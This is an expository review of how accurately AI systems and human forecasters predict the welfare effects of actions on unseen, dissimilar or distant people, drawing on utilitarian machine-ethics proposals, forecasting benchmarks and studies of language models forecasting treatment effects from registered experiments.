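# How well AI systems can forecast the effects of their actions on distant, unseen people when they maximise total welfare

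## What a system that maximises total welfare has to forecast

Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, with every person counting equally. Jeremy Bentham gave it its classic statement in the late eighteenth century. Since the early 1990s, researchers in machine ethics, which studies how to build moral standards into machines, have discussed it as a principle an artificial agent could use to choose its actions. Such an agent would have to estimate how each possible action changes the lives of everyone the action affects, including people it never observes. Some of them live in other countries or in later decades, and the action may affect them only through prices, customs or other people's behaviour.

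*Towards the Ethical Robot* (Gips, 1991) divides the agent's task into four parts: describing the present situation, listing the possible actions, predicting the situation each action would produce, and scoring that situation. The score is a weighted sum over persons, in which a utilitarian gives everyone equal weight and an egoist gives all the weight to himself. Gips treated scoring as the ethical component and mentioned the "extreme difficulty" of prediction only in passing, although prediction is the part that gets harder as more people are affected.

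### The sum and its differences

A general form of the rule appears in Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*. The best action is the one whose consequences have the highest expected value, which means the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They count all consequences, however late or indirect, and in the utilitarian version the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being. Written person by person and measured against a default, the rule becomes:

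choose the action *a* that maximises E( Σᵢ ( uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(0) ) )

Here uᵢ(a) is the welfare of person *i* if the system takes action *a*, and uᵢ(0) is that person's welfare under the default, usually that the system does nothing. Σᵢ adds over all the people affected, and E takes the expected value. Aggregate welfare is the sum of how well each affected person's life goes. Card and Smith also write a version that adds up value over time and multiplies the value of later periods by a discount factor. At a factor of 0 only the immediate consequences count, and at 1 every period counts equally. They doubt there is a good moral reason to discount, and the formula above does not discount.

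Subtracting the default does not change the ranking of actions, because the same number comes off every action's score, but it does show how much a system does not need to forecast. To compare actions *a* and *b*, the system needs only the expected sum of uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b), so anyone who fares equally well under both drops out. A system choosing between two vaccination schedules for a district does not need to forecast the next recession unless the schedules affect it. Card and Smith describe a decision as a branching point in the universe, where each branch must be evaluated as a whole. Whatever the branches share cancels out when they are compared. How much they share is disputed, since small acts may change a great deal in the long run. Some philosophers conclude that we face cluelessness, meaning that we have no adequate basis for judging which of two actions has the better total consequences.

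Statisticians call the difference uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(0) a treatment effect. It measures how much an action changes an outcome compared with not taking it. The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over a group. Nobody can observe the effect on a single person, because each person lives through only one of the two alternatives. Card and Smith give the example of a lender who learns whether approved applicants repay but not whether refused applicants would have repaid. A randomised experiment can estimate the average effect for a group by assigning people to the action by chance and comparing average outcomes with and without it. For people outside the experiment, the system has to infer the effect from something else.

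The formula also assumes that one person's welfare can be added to another's. Gips thought this a "tremendous problem of measurement", and for that reason saw more hope for robots in moral rules. Card and Smith also object that a sum ignores how unequally welfare is spread. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) describes numerous "free variables" in consequentialist theories, on which people's intuitions conflict, so two machines with identical forecasts could still choose differently. Perfect forecasts would not settle these disputes, but one of them affects what a system has to forecast. If welfare depends on fine details of a person's circumstances, a system has to predict those details before it can put a number on uᵢ(a). Card and Smith suspect that this could be infeasible even for a single state of the world.

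### Unseen, dissimilar and distant

A learned system makes predictions or choices based on training data. Examples include language models, reinforcement learners (which improve their choices by trial and reward) and statistical rules that select who receives a benefit. The data come from particular people, but the system's actions can affect many others. Unseen people are affected by an action, but the system has no individual data about them and gets no response from them. Dissimilar people differ from the people in the data in their circumstances, culture or wants. A distant effect arrives late, far away or through several other people.

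A person can be unseen without being distant from the people a programme serves or different from them. A tenant whose rent rises because the programme drew newcomers to her street is unseen, though she may live next door to the people served and resemble them closely. An average from the data might describe her reaction well enough, provided the data cover rising rents. A subsistence farmer whom the same programme affects through food prices ten years later is unseen, dissimilar and distant. The system would need separate grounds for applying its estimates to his way of life, to a longer period and to an effect that comes through a market.

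Comparing such different effects requires a common unit, usually the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely an outcome varies from person to person. If welfare follows a bell curve, an improvement of 0.5 SD moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 69th percentile. But one SD of welfare may be a smaller amount in a very equal society than in an unequal one, so adding SDs across populations assumes that an SD is worth roughly the same in each.

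### A programme with 1,000 participants and 1,000,000 bystanders

Suppose that a programme serves 1,000 people and raises the welfare of each by 0.5 SD. That is a gain of 500 units, where a unit is one SD for one person. The programme also touches 1,000,000 unseen people slightly. They might compete with the participants for jobs, or pay a little more or less for what they buy. If the average effect on them is *m*, the net effect is

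500 + 1,000,000 × *m*

and this equals zero when *m* is −0.0005 SD. Below that figure the programme does net harm.

| Average effect on the unseen (SD) | Total for the unseen | Net effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| +0.0005 | +500 | +1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | +500 |
| −0.0005 | −500 | 0 |
| −0.001 | −1,000 | −500 |
| −0.01 | −10,000 | −9,500 |

A loss of 0.0005 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49.98th, a change far too small for anyone to notice. But the average loss would also be 0.0005 SD if 1,000 of the million people lost 0.5 SD each and the rest lost nothing. In that case, the programme would only have shifted welfare from one group to another of the same size.

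The system ranks actions by their expected effects, so it has to count even unlikely harms. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to no average effect on unseen people and a 10% probability to an average effect of −0.01 SD. The expected average effect is then −0.001 SD, which makes the programme 500 units worse in expectation than doing nothing. An equally likely benefit of the same size would raise the expected total by as much as this harm lowers it.

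Precision matters only near the break-even point. A forecast of +0.0001 leads to the right decision even if the truth is +0.02, which is 200 times larger, whereas a forecast of −0.0004 leads to the wrong one if the truth is −0.0006. What the system has to forecast also depends on which options it is comparing. If a second version of the programme would give the same 1,000 people 300 units in total and affect the million in exactly the same way, the first version is better by 200 units. The system can work this out without forecasting the effect on the million, but it needs that forecast to decide whether to run either version.

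### Computation, data and the uncertainty that remains

The forecasting burden is the computation and data a system needs to rank actions by their total effect, plus the resolvable uncertainty it must resolve to do so. It excludes uncertainty that no data can remove. Distinguishing these problems is useful because a faster computer helps with calculation but does little for a lack of data.

The computation grows quickly because actions come in combinations. Thirty yes-or-no choices make more than a billion possible plans, and in principle each plan needs its own forecast for everyone it affects. Looking further ahead multiplies the work because, as Card and Smith note, the number of possible worlds to consider grows exponentially over time. Deliberation also uses time and resources, so deciding how long to calculate is itself a choice with consequences. A planner can greatly reduce the work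 by discarding most plans early and grouping people whose situations are alike.

Suppose researchers could expose a random half of the million bystanders to the programme's side effects, shield the other half, and measure everyone's welfare perfectly afterwards. The standard error of the estimated average effect (the typical size of its chance error) would be about 0.002 SD, four times the break-even figure. If the researchers had also measured everyone's welfare beforehand, and the two measurements correlated at 0.9, the standard error would fall to about 0.0009 SD. That is still too large to show whether the true effect is above or below −0.0005 SD if it is close to that figure. The bystanders would also no longer be unseen once researchers had measured their welfare. Direct measurement can rule out a large average harm in this example, but a small one has to be judged from knowledge of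 how the programme affects bystanders, such as how many jobs its participants take from others.

Even perfect data collection would leave some uncertainty. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until they dominate. Card and Smith point out that even with complete knowledge of how the universe works, forecasts would be limited by imprecision about the present. If errors double every month, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by about ten months. They add that a decision maker does not know how well its own model matches the true probabilities, so it is also unsure how uncertain it should be.

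A system can still rank its actions when some events are unpredictable. An unforeseeable earthquake cancels out of the comparison if it is equally likely and equally damaging whichever action the system takes. Ranking becomes difficult when an action may change the odds and the system has no grounds for saying in which direction. Card and Smith warn against overstating this difficulty, arguing that people are not totally ignorant and that trying to help others generally does more good than trying to harm them. That is a fair point about the 1,000 people served, but it is much less clear whether it applies to the million, whom the programme was never designed to help.

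### Proposals for welfare-maximising machines and the first objections

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argued on formal grounds that AI should have utilitarian ethics. Rules conflict. If an agent can compare any two outcomes and its preferences are not circular, a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, can express those preferences and resolve the conflicts. This argument supports scoring outcomes in general, but the score need not be the sum of everyone's welfare. Hibbard wanted machines to learn human values statistically because he thought people could not state them adequately as rules.

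Hibbard also expected machines to become very good at social forecasting. In one of his scenarios, a company supplies everyone with an electronic companion, and the company's central server combines what it learns about each customer into a model of society detailed enough to predict how an idea will spread. Hibbard tells the story as a warning, since no human could understand such a model or design detailed safeguards into it. The server predicts well because it has data on nearly everybody, which leaves few people unseen. Hibbard conceded that his own proposed design was "collectivist and intrusive".

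In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Caspar Oesterheld argued for preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy preferences as much as possible rather than maximise pleasure. He argued that people whom a powerful machine might harm have reason to care only about what it brings about, not about its intentions or whether it obeys rules. He also thought that a machine that satisfies preferences would avoid outcomes that nobody wants. However, this protection requires the machine to know what people want, so it would also have to forecast the preferences of people it cannot see.

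The objection that such forecasting is too hard is about as old as the proposals. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published an article in 2000 on the prospects for artificial moral agents. In an interview, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) recalled that they began by asking whether theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed. He answered that there is not enough time in the world to compute all the consequences of an action, even with perfect information. A Yale Scientific article on the work of Wendell Wallach, who has also written with Allen, said that utilitarianism looks attractive for machines because it is "inherently computational", but that it is unclear where to stop counting consequences. Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, named computational limits and the complexity of the world among the reasons why machine ethics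 cannot guarantee ethical behaviour.

Although any capable planner has to predict the results of its actions, a system that maximises total welfare has to consider more of them than a machine that plays chess or routes parcels, because it can ignore only those that leave everybody's welfare unchanged. Allen's objection is sound against a machine that tries to trace every consequence, but weaker against one that only has to rank its options, because a ranking can be right even if the machine hasn't computed most consequences.

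Oesterheld accepted the objection in its strong form. He wrote that computing all consequences is "impractical, even for a superintelligent robot", and concluded that any sufficiently intelligent consequentialist agent will set up rules and intuitions to simplify its decisions. Allen similarly concluded that moral agents need dispositions to react in acceptable ways. But Oesterheld values these shortcuts only as a means to good consequences, while Allen treats duties, consequences and dispositions as separate considerations, none of which is paramount. John Stuart Mill had defended utilitarianism in a related way in the nineteenth century, replying to critics that long experience has already taught people what effects actions tend to have.

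An agent that follows rules does not have to calculate the effects of each choice. Somebody still has to find out which rules have the best results, and Card and Smith observe that uncertainty about the world makes this difficult too. It is therefore an open question how well learned systems forecast effects on people who are unseen, dissimilar or distant, and whether learning reduces the need for such forecasts by replacing calculation with rules and estimates shaped by experience. A system that forecasts badly might still have learned good habits from the results of its past actions. But it gets no response from unseen people, so it is hard to see at first how it could learn good habits towards them.

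## Forecasting the average effect of an action

Predicting the effect of an action is different from predicting an event. If a system forecasts a district's unemployment rate for next year, anyone can check the forecast a year later. But waiting is not enough to check a forecast of how much a job programme will change that rate, because this treatment effect is the difference between the rate with the programme and the rate without it, and only one of the two can be observed. Skill at predicting events therefore helps a system that maximises aggregate welfare only if it carries over to predicting effects.

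Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) explains why a conditional forecast does not isolate the effect of an action. Suppose governments put job programmes where unemployment is worst, and someone asks whether a district will have above-average unemployment if it gets a programme. The correct answer is yes, even if every programme lowers unemployment, because the forecast reflects both the programme's effect and the reason the district got it.

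### AI systems and the best human forecasters

AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters at predicting events. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, built by the company Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time if the two were equally good. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, and the institute notes that they fit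 parity better than outperformance.

ForecastBench generates some questions automatically from time series such as economic indicators and share prices, and takes others, often about one-off events, from prediction platforms. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions, which no system had done before. The change was quick, given that the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier analysis, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had found superforecasters ahead by 0.017 on the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The analysis extrapolated that LLMs would match superforecasters in November 2026.

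The evidence on human forecasters is weaker than the evidence on AI, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives figures from Metaculus, another forecasting platform, where professionals scored higher than a team of the best bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The two results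 are not directly comparable, because the Cup had hundreds of entrants rather than a selected team of professionals.

Good Judgment also objected that AI systems may rely on market prices to forecast, which matters more for a system that maximises welfare. The institute had found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, and nobody has established how far the current leaders also rely on prices. Markets exist for elections and interest-rate decisions, but nobody trades on what an untried programme will do to people it was never meant for, so a system that needs prices to forecast well would have none to use.

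There is also some direct evidence that skill at predicting events does not fully carry over to conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought that the systems of late 2026 still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions. To study causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which a researcher can load a saved position, change one thing and compare what happens with and without the change.

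### Vivalt's test on registered experiments

In the real world, a randomised experiment comes closest to replaying history, because it measures an average difference that researchers can compare with a forecast. Many economists register an experiment in advance by publishing a description of the intervention, the participants, the outcomes and often the planned analysis. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models these descriptions for recent experiments, asked them to forecast the effects, and compared the forecasts with the results researchers later released.

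Claude Opus 5 proposed the questions from the registration documents and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Neither model received the finished papers. One question, about a pricing experiment, was by how many percentage points eight of the treatments, taken together, would change the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something. The models produced 14,103 questions about 39 papers, but most had no unique numerical answer in the paper, and others failed later checks on units or on whether the question matched the result. That left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The papers cover subjects such as tutoring software, help for job seekers, HIV medication and property-tax appeals, and all but two used randomisation.

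The models had only the documents to work from, with no internet access or other tools. For each question they gave an average forecast and a range, mostly in the outcome's own units, and Vivalt converted the forecasts into standard deviations (SDs). If half of a population does something, the SD of that yes-or-no outcome is 0.5, so a forecast rise of 4 percentage points becomes 0.08 SD.

Each model was tested only on papers whose findings first became public after its developer's stated knowledge cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, that cutoff is 30 April 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Two of those papers, one on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and one on admissions to nursing homes, supply 594 of the questions. To keep them from dominating the results, Vivalt averaged the squared errors within each paper and then weighted all papers equally.

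### The size of the errors

Vivalt compared Astra with two simple rules. One always predicts no effect. The other predicts that each paper's effect will equal the average effect found in the other papers from the same period.

| Forecast | Median absolute error (SD) | Mean absolute error (SD) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Mean of the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
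| Always zero | – | – | 0.040 |

If someone always predicts zero, their error equals the effect, so their mean squared error of 0.040 is also the average squared size of the reported effects. Its square root, 0.2 SD, gives a typical effect size, while the square root of Astra's mean squared error is about 0.15 SD. Astra's forecasts therefore reduced mean squared error by a little under half compared with always predicting zero. Their mean absolute error was about a fifth lower than that from predicting the average of the other papers. The forecasts are clearly informative, but their errors are not small compared with the effects.

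Part of the forecast error comes from chance error in the experiments' reported effects, which no forecaster can predict. For 538 questions, Vivalt had the standard error of the reported effect and subtracted its square from the squared forecast error to estimate how far the forecasts were from the true effects. This reduces Astra's mean squared error on these questions from 0.024 to 0.015, so noise in the experiments accounts for nearly two fifths of the original error.

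A few badly forecast papers account for much of the remaining error. When Vivalt left out one paper at a time, Astra's mean squared error ranged from 0.018 to 0.022, which implies that one of the 21 papers contributes about a fifth of the total. Most forecasts came close but some missed badly, which also explains the gap between the median and mean errors. The median is therefore a poor guide for a system that adds up effects, because one large miss can outweigh many small ones.

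Averaging many answers from one model would leave most of its error in place. When Vivalt repeated the same requests, Astra's answers changed by about 0.011 SD on average, roughly a tenth of its mean error. Newer models improved only slowly. On Astra's 862 questions, GPT-5.1 had a mean squared error of 0.030, and the five later models all scored between 0.021 and 0.024.

It is unclear whether Astra's forecasts are more accurate than predictions based on earlier studies. Vivalt took an older collection of 635 evaluations of development programmes and predicted each study's result from other studies of the same intervention and outcome. The mean squared error was 0.095, more than four times Astra's. But the effects in the older collection were larger, which allows larger errors. After Vivalt scaled them down to match the new papers, the error fell to 0.035, and the remaining gap to Astra could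 be due to chance (p = 0.12).

### Stated uncertainty and the length of the description

Bad forecasts do less damage if the system can tell in advance which ones to distrust. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. For five of the six models, including Astra, the ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the effects. GPT-5.1's ranges contained 65.3%, the only shortfall too large to attribute to chance. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors. A system could therefore run a small trial before acting when its range is wide, and skip the trial when its range is narrow.

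The forecasts also had nearly the right scale. Vivalt fitted a line through forecasts and reported effects. A slope of 1 would mean that when a forecast is 0.1 SD larger, the reported effect is also 0.1 SD larger on average. On the papers released from May, the slopes were 0.86 for both Astra and Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5, so differences between forecasts were slightly too large. Unlike the mean squared errors above, these slopes give every question equal weight, so they depend heavily on the two papers with the most questions.

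Vivalt found that studies with longer registration documents tended to be easier to forecast, after controlling for the source of the document, though the relationship varied between models and sources. She suggests that researchers could get better forecasts by describing their studies more fully, but acknowledges that the studies themselves may differ. For example, a team that has run a pilot and settled every detail writes a longer plan, and may also be testing something more predictable. The distinction matters to a system considering an action nobody has tried, because it would have to write the description itself, and a longer description would help only if it added real information about the place and the people.

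### Results that leak into the training data

All of these figures would be weak evidence of forecasting ability if the models' training data included the results. Language models learn from a large share of the public internet, and a model trained on a paper's abstract can recall the finding instead of predicting it. The same concern applies to event forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that several papers claiming to beat superforecasters tested their systems on questions that had already resolved.

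A model's training data may include findings from a paper published after its cut-off date, because findings often circulate before the paper does. Vivalt therefore searched for seminar abstracts, slides, companion papers and press reports, and excluded a paper entirely if any of its results had come out early. Vivalt also had the models report any results they recalled. They reported none from the 39 papers but some from papers that Vivalt had excluded, which suggests that this check can detect leaks.

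The oldest model, GPT-5.1, provides even better evidence because OpenAI puts its knowledge cut-off at September 2024, long before any of these results appeared. On the papers released from May 2026, its mean squared error was 0.030, compared with 0.035 for using the other papers' average as the forecast. The four papers released in January are a harder test because their effects were unusually large. Vivalt's averages imply a mean squared error on those four papers of about 0.04 for GPT-5.1 and about 0.34 for always predicting zero. GPT-5.1 could not have recalled those effects from its training data, so it must have inferred much of their size from the registration documents.

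Five of those 39 documents, however, contained strong hints because they described findings from pilot studies. The nursing-home plan reported racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three outcomes in an earlier trial, and the Brazilian plan gave pilot figures on coupon use and news reading. Excluding the papers with pilot findings leaves only 251 of Astra's 862 questions. Astra's mean squared error then rises slightly, to 0.023, while the error from using the other papers' average as the forecast rises to 0.038. Astra's advantage therefore does not depend on the pilots, though this check covers only 18 papers.

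### Simulated respondents and inflated effects

Older language models could already rank effects well, but they were poor at estimating their size. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published the main evidence in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a varied set of Americans would answer the survey after seeing each version of the experimental material, and used the difference between the average simulated answers as the forecast.

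These forecasts correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. But the predicted effects were around twice as large as the measured ones, as Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, stresses in a commentary on the study.

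A correlation cannot reveal this fault, because doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. For example, if three actions have true effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 SD and the forecasts are exactly twice those values, the correlation is perfect and the ranking is right. But the errors are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 SD, the same as if every forecast had been zero.

Whether inflated forecasts matter depends on the decision. A health ministry choosing which of three equally costly letters to send, with no other effects to consider, only has to rank them correctly. But a system weighing a benefit to participants against a loss to everyone else has to know how large the effects are. If the programme with 1,000 participants raised their welfare by 0.25 SD instead of the forecast 0.5, the gain would be 250 units, and an average loss of 0.00025 SD across the million bystanders would cancel it.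 If the system knows how inflated its forecasts are, it can shrink them to correct for this, which matters most when it adds up many forecasts.

The study also covered 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments side by side, with 606 effects in all. Correlations were lower than in the surveys, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. This is a reason not to read too much into the survey results. Participants in the surveys mostly read a text and answered questions straight afterwards, which gives a language model an advantage because both the treatment and the response consist of words.

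Vivalt's forecasts were much less inflated, but her models were newer and they forecast the effects directly instead of simulating respondents. Nobody can tell from these two studies which difference mattered more.

Results from other experiments are also mixed. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4's forecasts and the results of a large experiment on emotions and gender. The correlation was 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous generation. *The AI interviewer* reports that researchers who used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Interactions determine who gains and who loses from an action, so a system that gets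 only the main effects right may misjudge people for whom the action works differently.

### The human record

People make similar mistakes. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on a platform where researchers collect predictions about their studies. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, though the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field did not help.

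Higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy, the reverse of what Vivalt found for the ranges that language models gave. If that difference holds up, it may matter more in practice than a small reduction in average error, because a decision maker has to know when to look for better evidence. The difference still needs a direct test, because the two studies measured uncertainty differently and on different projects. Vivalt's test of language models had no human forecasters answering the same questions, so it cannot show that the models forecast better than economists.

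Much of the accuracy of human forecasts comes from pooling them. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, an earlier study of 208 academic experts and 15 treatments, the average forecast correlated 0.77 with the results, and 96% of the individual forecasters did worse than that average. A policy maker usually hears from only one expert or a few, so a language model that matches a pooled forecast is an improvement. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that combining the model's predictions with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend similarly correcting human forecasts by shrinking them and giving more weight to forecasters with good records.

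### From enrolled participants to everyone affected

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people whom researchers enrolled in a study or whose behaviour they set out to measure. The researchers chose treatments they thought might have an effect and outcomes where they expected to see it, and they described their plans in enough detail for a model to use. Vivalt warns that such studies may be the easiest to forecast. A system that searches through thousands of possible actions will often consider ones that no researcher has thought worth testing, and nobody has measured how accurately AI systems forecast the effects of those actions.

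The experiments also measured outcomes other than welfare, such as purchases, test scores, perceived corruption and responses to enquiries at nursing homes. A gain of 0.1 SD in a mathematics score may improve a child's life by much less than 0.1 SD, or by more if it helps the child get into a better school. A system has to convert such outcomes into welfare before it can add them up, and these tests do not measure how well it would do so. Forecasts for people in other countries and cultures need separate tests.

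Harms to third parties are especially likely to go unmeasured. If a programme raises rents equally for the treated and untreated groups in an experiment, the measured difference between the groups will not include the increase, and neither will a perfect forecast of the published result.

Astra's mean error of 0.098 SD is not directly comparable with the break-even point of 0.0005 SD from the example with a million bystanders. The mean error is the typical error in forecasting a measured effect on the people in a study, while the break-even point is the average loss to bystanders that would cancel the programme's benefit. The ratio of about 200 between them therefore does not show that forecasts are 200 times too coarse.

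An error of 0.098 SD in the forecast for participants is tolerable. With a forecast gain of 0.5 SD, it changes their total gain from 500 units to 402 or 598, and moves the break-even point for bystanders to about −0.0004 or −0.0006 SD. Either way, the programme still looks good if the bystanders lose nothing and bad if they lose 0.001 SD each.

For the bystanders, the forecasting error would probably be far below 0.098 SD, because the effects on them are much smaller. Someone who predicts zero for an effect of 0.001 SD is wrong by only 0.001 SD. Nobody has measured how accurately a system can forecast effects on bystanders, but suppose it did as well, relative to the size of the effects, as Astra did for participants. Astra's typical error, after correcting for noise in the experiments, was about 60% of the typical effect. If effects on bystanders were typically 0.001 SD, the typical error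 would be about 0.0006 SD, or 600 units across a million people, which is more than the programme's whole benefit to its participants.

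## Forecasting effects on people unlike those in the data

Suppose an experiment finds that a job programme raises its participants' welfare by 0.5 SD on average, and an AI system must decide whether to run the programme in another district. People there differ from the participants in schooling, work and much else, so the average effect on them may differ too. Statisticians use the word "transport" for applying an effect estimated in one population to another.

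### Reweighting by kind of person

The simplest method sorts people into kinds, takes the effect on each kind from the experiment, and weights it by that kind's share of the new population:

average effect in the new population = Σₖ ( pₖ × τₖ )

Here τₖ is the average effect on people of kind *k* in the experiment, pₖ is that kind's share of the new population, and Σₖ sums over all kinds. For the job programme, the kinds might be people with and without secondary schooling.

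| Kind of person | Effect (SD) | Share in the experiment | Share in the new district |
|---|---|---|---|
| With secondary schooling | 0.6 | 80% | 20% |
| Without secondary schooling | 0.1 | 20% | 80% |
| Average effect (SD) | | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The programme does far more for people with secondary schooling, who are a minority in the new district. If it served 1,000 people there, it would produce 200 units of welfare. A system that copied the experiment's average would predict 500, overstating the benefit 2.5 times even if the experiment contained no error. An average loss of 0.0002 SD across a million bystanders would cancel the 200-unit gain.

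Reweighting can work for unseen people because it requires no data on any individual in the new district, and a census can supply the group shares. The estimate becomes noisier, however, because most of the weight falls on the group with the fewest participants. If the experiment enrolled 1,000 people and put half of each group on the programme, the standard error would be about 0.06 SD for the experiment's own population and 0.11 SD for the new district.

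Reweighting the data to match a new population gives the right answer if every kind of person in that population appears in the data and people of the same kind respond alike in both groups.

### How the conditions fail

Coverage fails if the new district contains people unlike anyone in the experiment. Suppose 20% of its people have secondary schooling, 50% do not, and the other 30% are nomadic herders, whom the experiment never enrolled. The average effect is then 0.17 + 0.3*x*, where *x* is the unknown effect on herders. If *x* is between −0.5 and +0.5 SD, the average effect is between 0.02 and 0.32 SD. Enrolling more people from the original district would not narrow that range.

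The assumption that people with the same recorded traits respond alike fails when an unrecorded factor changes the effect. A man who wants to keep farming his family's land may gain little from a job that a landless neighbour with the same schooling would welcome. The problem is hardest to detect when the unrecorded factor was the same for everyone in the experiment. If all the participants in a job-training experiment lived near employers who were hiring, their results cannot show how much the training would help people in places where no employers are hiring.

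A system could describe people in more detail, so that people it groups together really are alike. But more detail makes it harder to have data on every kind of person. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 kinds, so an experiment with 1,000 people could not include them all. Statisticians handle this by assuming that effects change smoothly with traits such as age or income, which lets them estimate the effect on a 40-year-old from people aged 35 and 45. The assumption is much riskier for people outside the range of the data.

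Effects on people whom an action reaches only indirectly are also hard to forecast, because these people do not receive the treatment that the experiment tested. For example, an experiment on job training does not show how a change in grain prices would affect a subsistence farmer, however well the system reweights the results.

### How much effects vary from place to place

Evidence from development programmes suggests that these failures are common. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) examined 635 evaluations, with 15,024 estimates for 20 types of programme, and found that effects varied widely. She later used the same collection as a benchmark for language models. According to *Generalisability*, a chapter on trial design, one study's result correctly predicted the sign of a similar study's result 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

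The size of an effect is even harder to generalize. *Eva Vivalt’s research suggests social science findings don’t generalize* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that the typical result differed by almost 100% from the average of earlier similar studies. If earlier studies averaged 0.1 SD, a typical new one would find an effect close to zero or 0.2 SD.

Some of this variation has causes other than differences between people. Results from small studies vary by chance, and researchers may publish or select the analyses that look best, so true effects probably vary less than measured ones. In slides on the same work, Vivalt (2019) listed both chance and selective reporting among the possible reasons for the variation, along with differences in context and in how organisations ran the programmes.

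The type of organisation running a programme seems to affect its results. Vivalt found smaller effects in programmes run by governments than in those run by academics or non-governmental organisations, even after controlling for sample size. Descriptions of the participants would not reveal this difference, which matters especially when a system learns from a charity's pilot and then recommends that a ministry serve millions of people. Vivalt also found that accounting for the characteristics of studies appreciably reduced the variation, so a system could predict part of it if it knew which characteristics to adjust for.

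### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A language model can produce a forecast for any kind of person, including the herders whom no experiment has covered. Researchers can have the model simulate these people's answers with and without the treatment, as Ashokkumar and colleagues did for Americans. Where there are no experiments, they cannot check the simulated effects, so they usually check whether the simulated answers resemble real people's. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether simulations that pass this check also get the effects right.

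Li and Ji used a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Its organisers had randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of 11 interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which was tested with a task that could get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

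Li and Ji gave three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) a profile of each participant, including age, country, education, household possessions and political views. For participants in an intervention group, the prompt also contained the intervention's text. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two simple regressions to the same kind of information.

| Method | Average error on one person's answer (points) | Average error on an average effect (points) |
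|---|---|---|
| Language models, basic prompt | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions, but their errors on average effects were about twice as large. To see how this can happen, suppose real people score 60 on average without an intervention and 63 with it. A model that simulates averages of 70 and 73 is 10 points too high both times but gets the 3-point effect exactly right. A model that simulates 60 and 67 is closer to the real averages but puts the effect at 7 points.

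Choosing a prompt for its realism usually made forecasts of average effects less accurate. Li and Ji tried prompts on members of the control group, as a researcher would have to do before an intervention had been tested. The most realistic answers came from a prompt that included the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental group. This prompt increased errors on average effects in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of effects on action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

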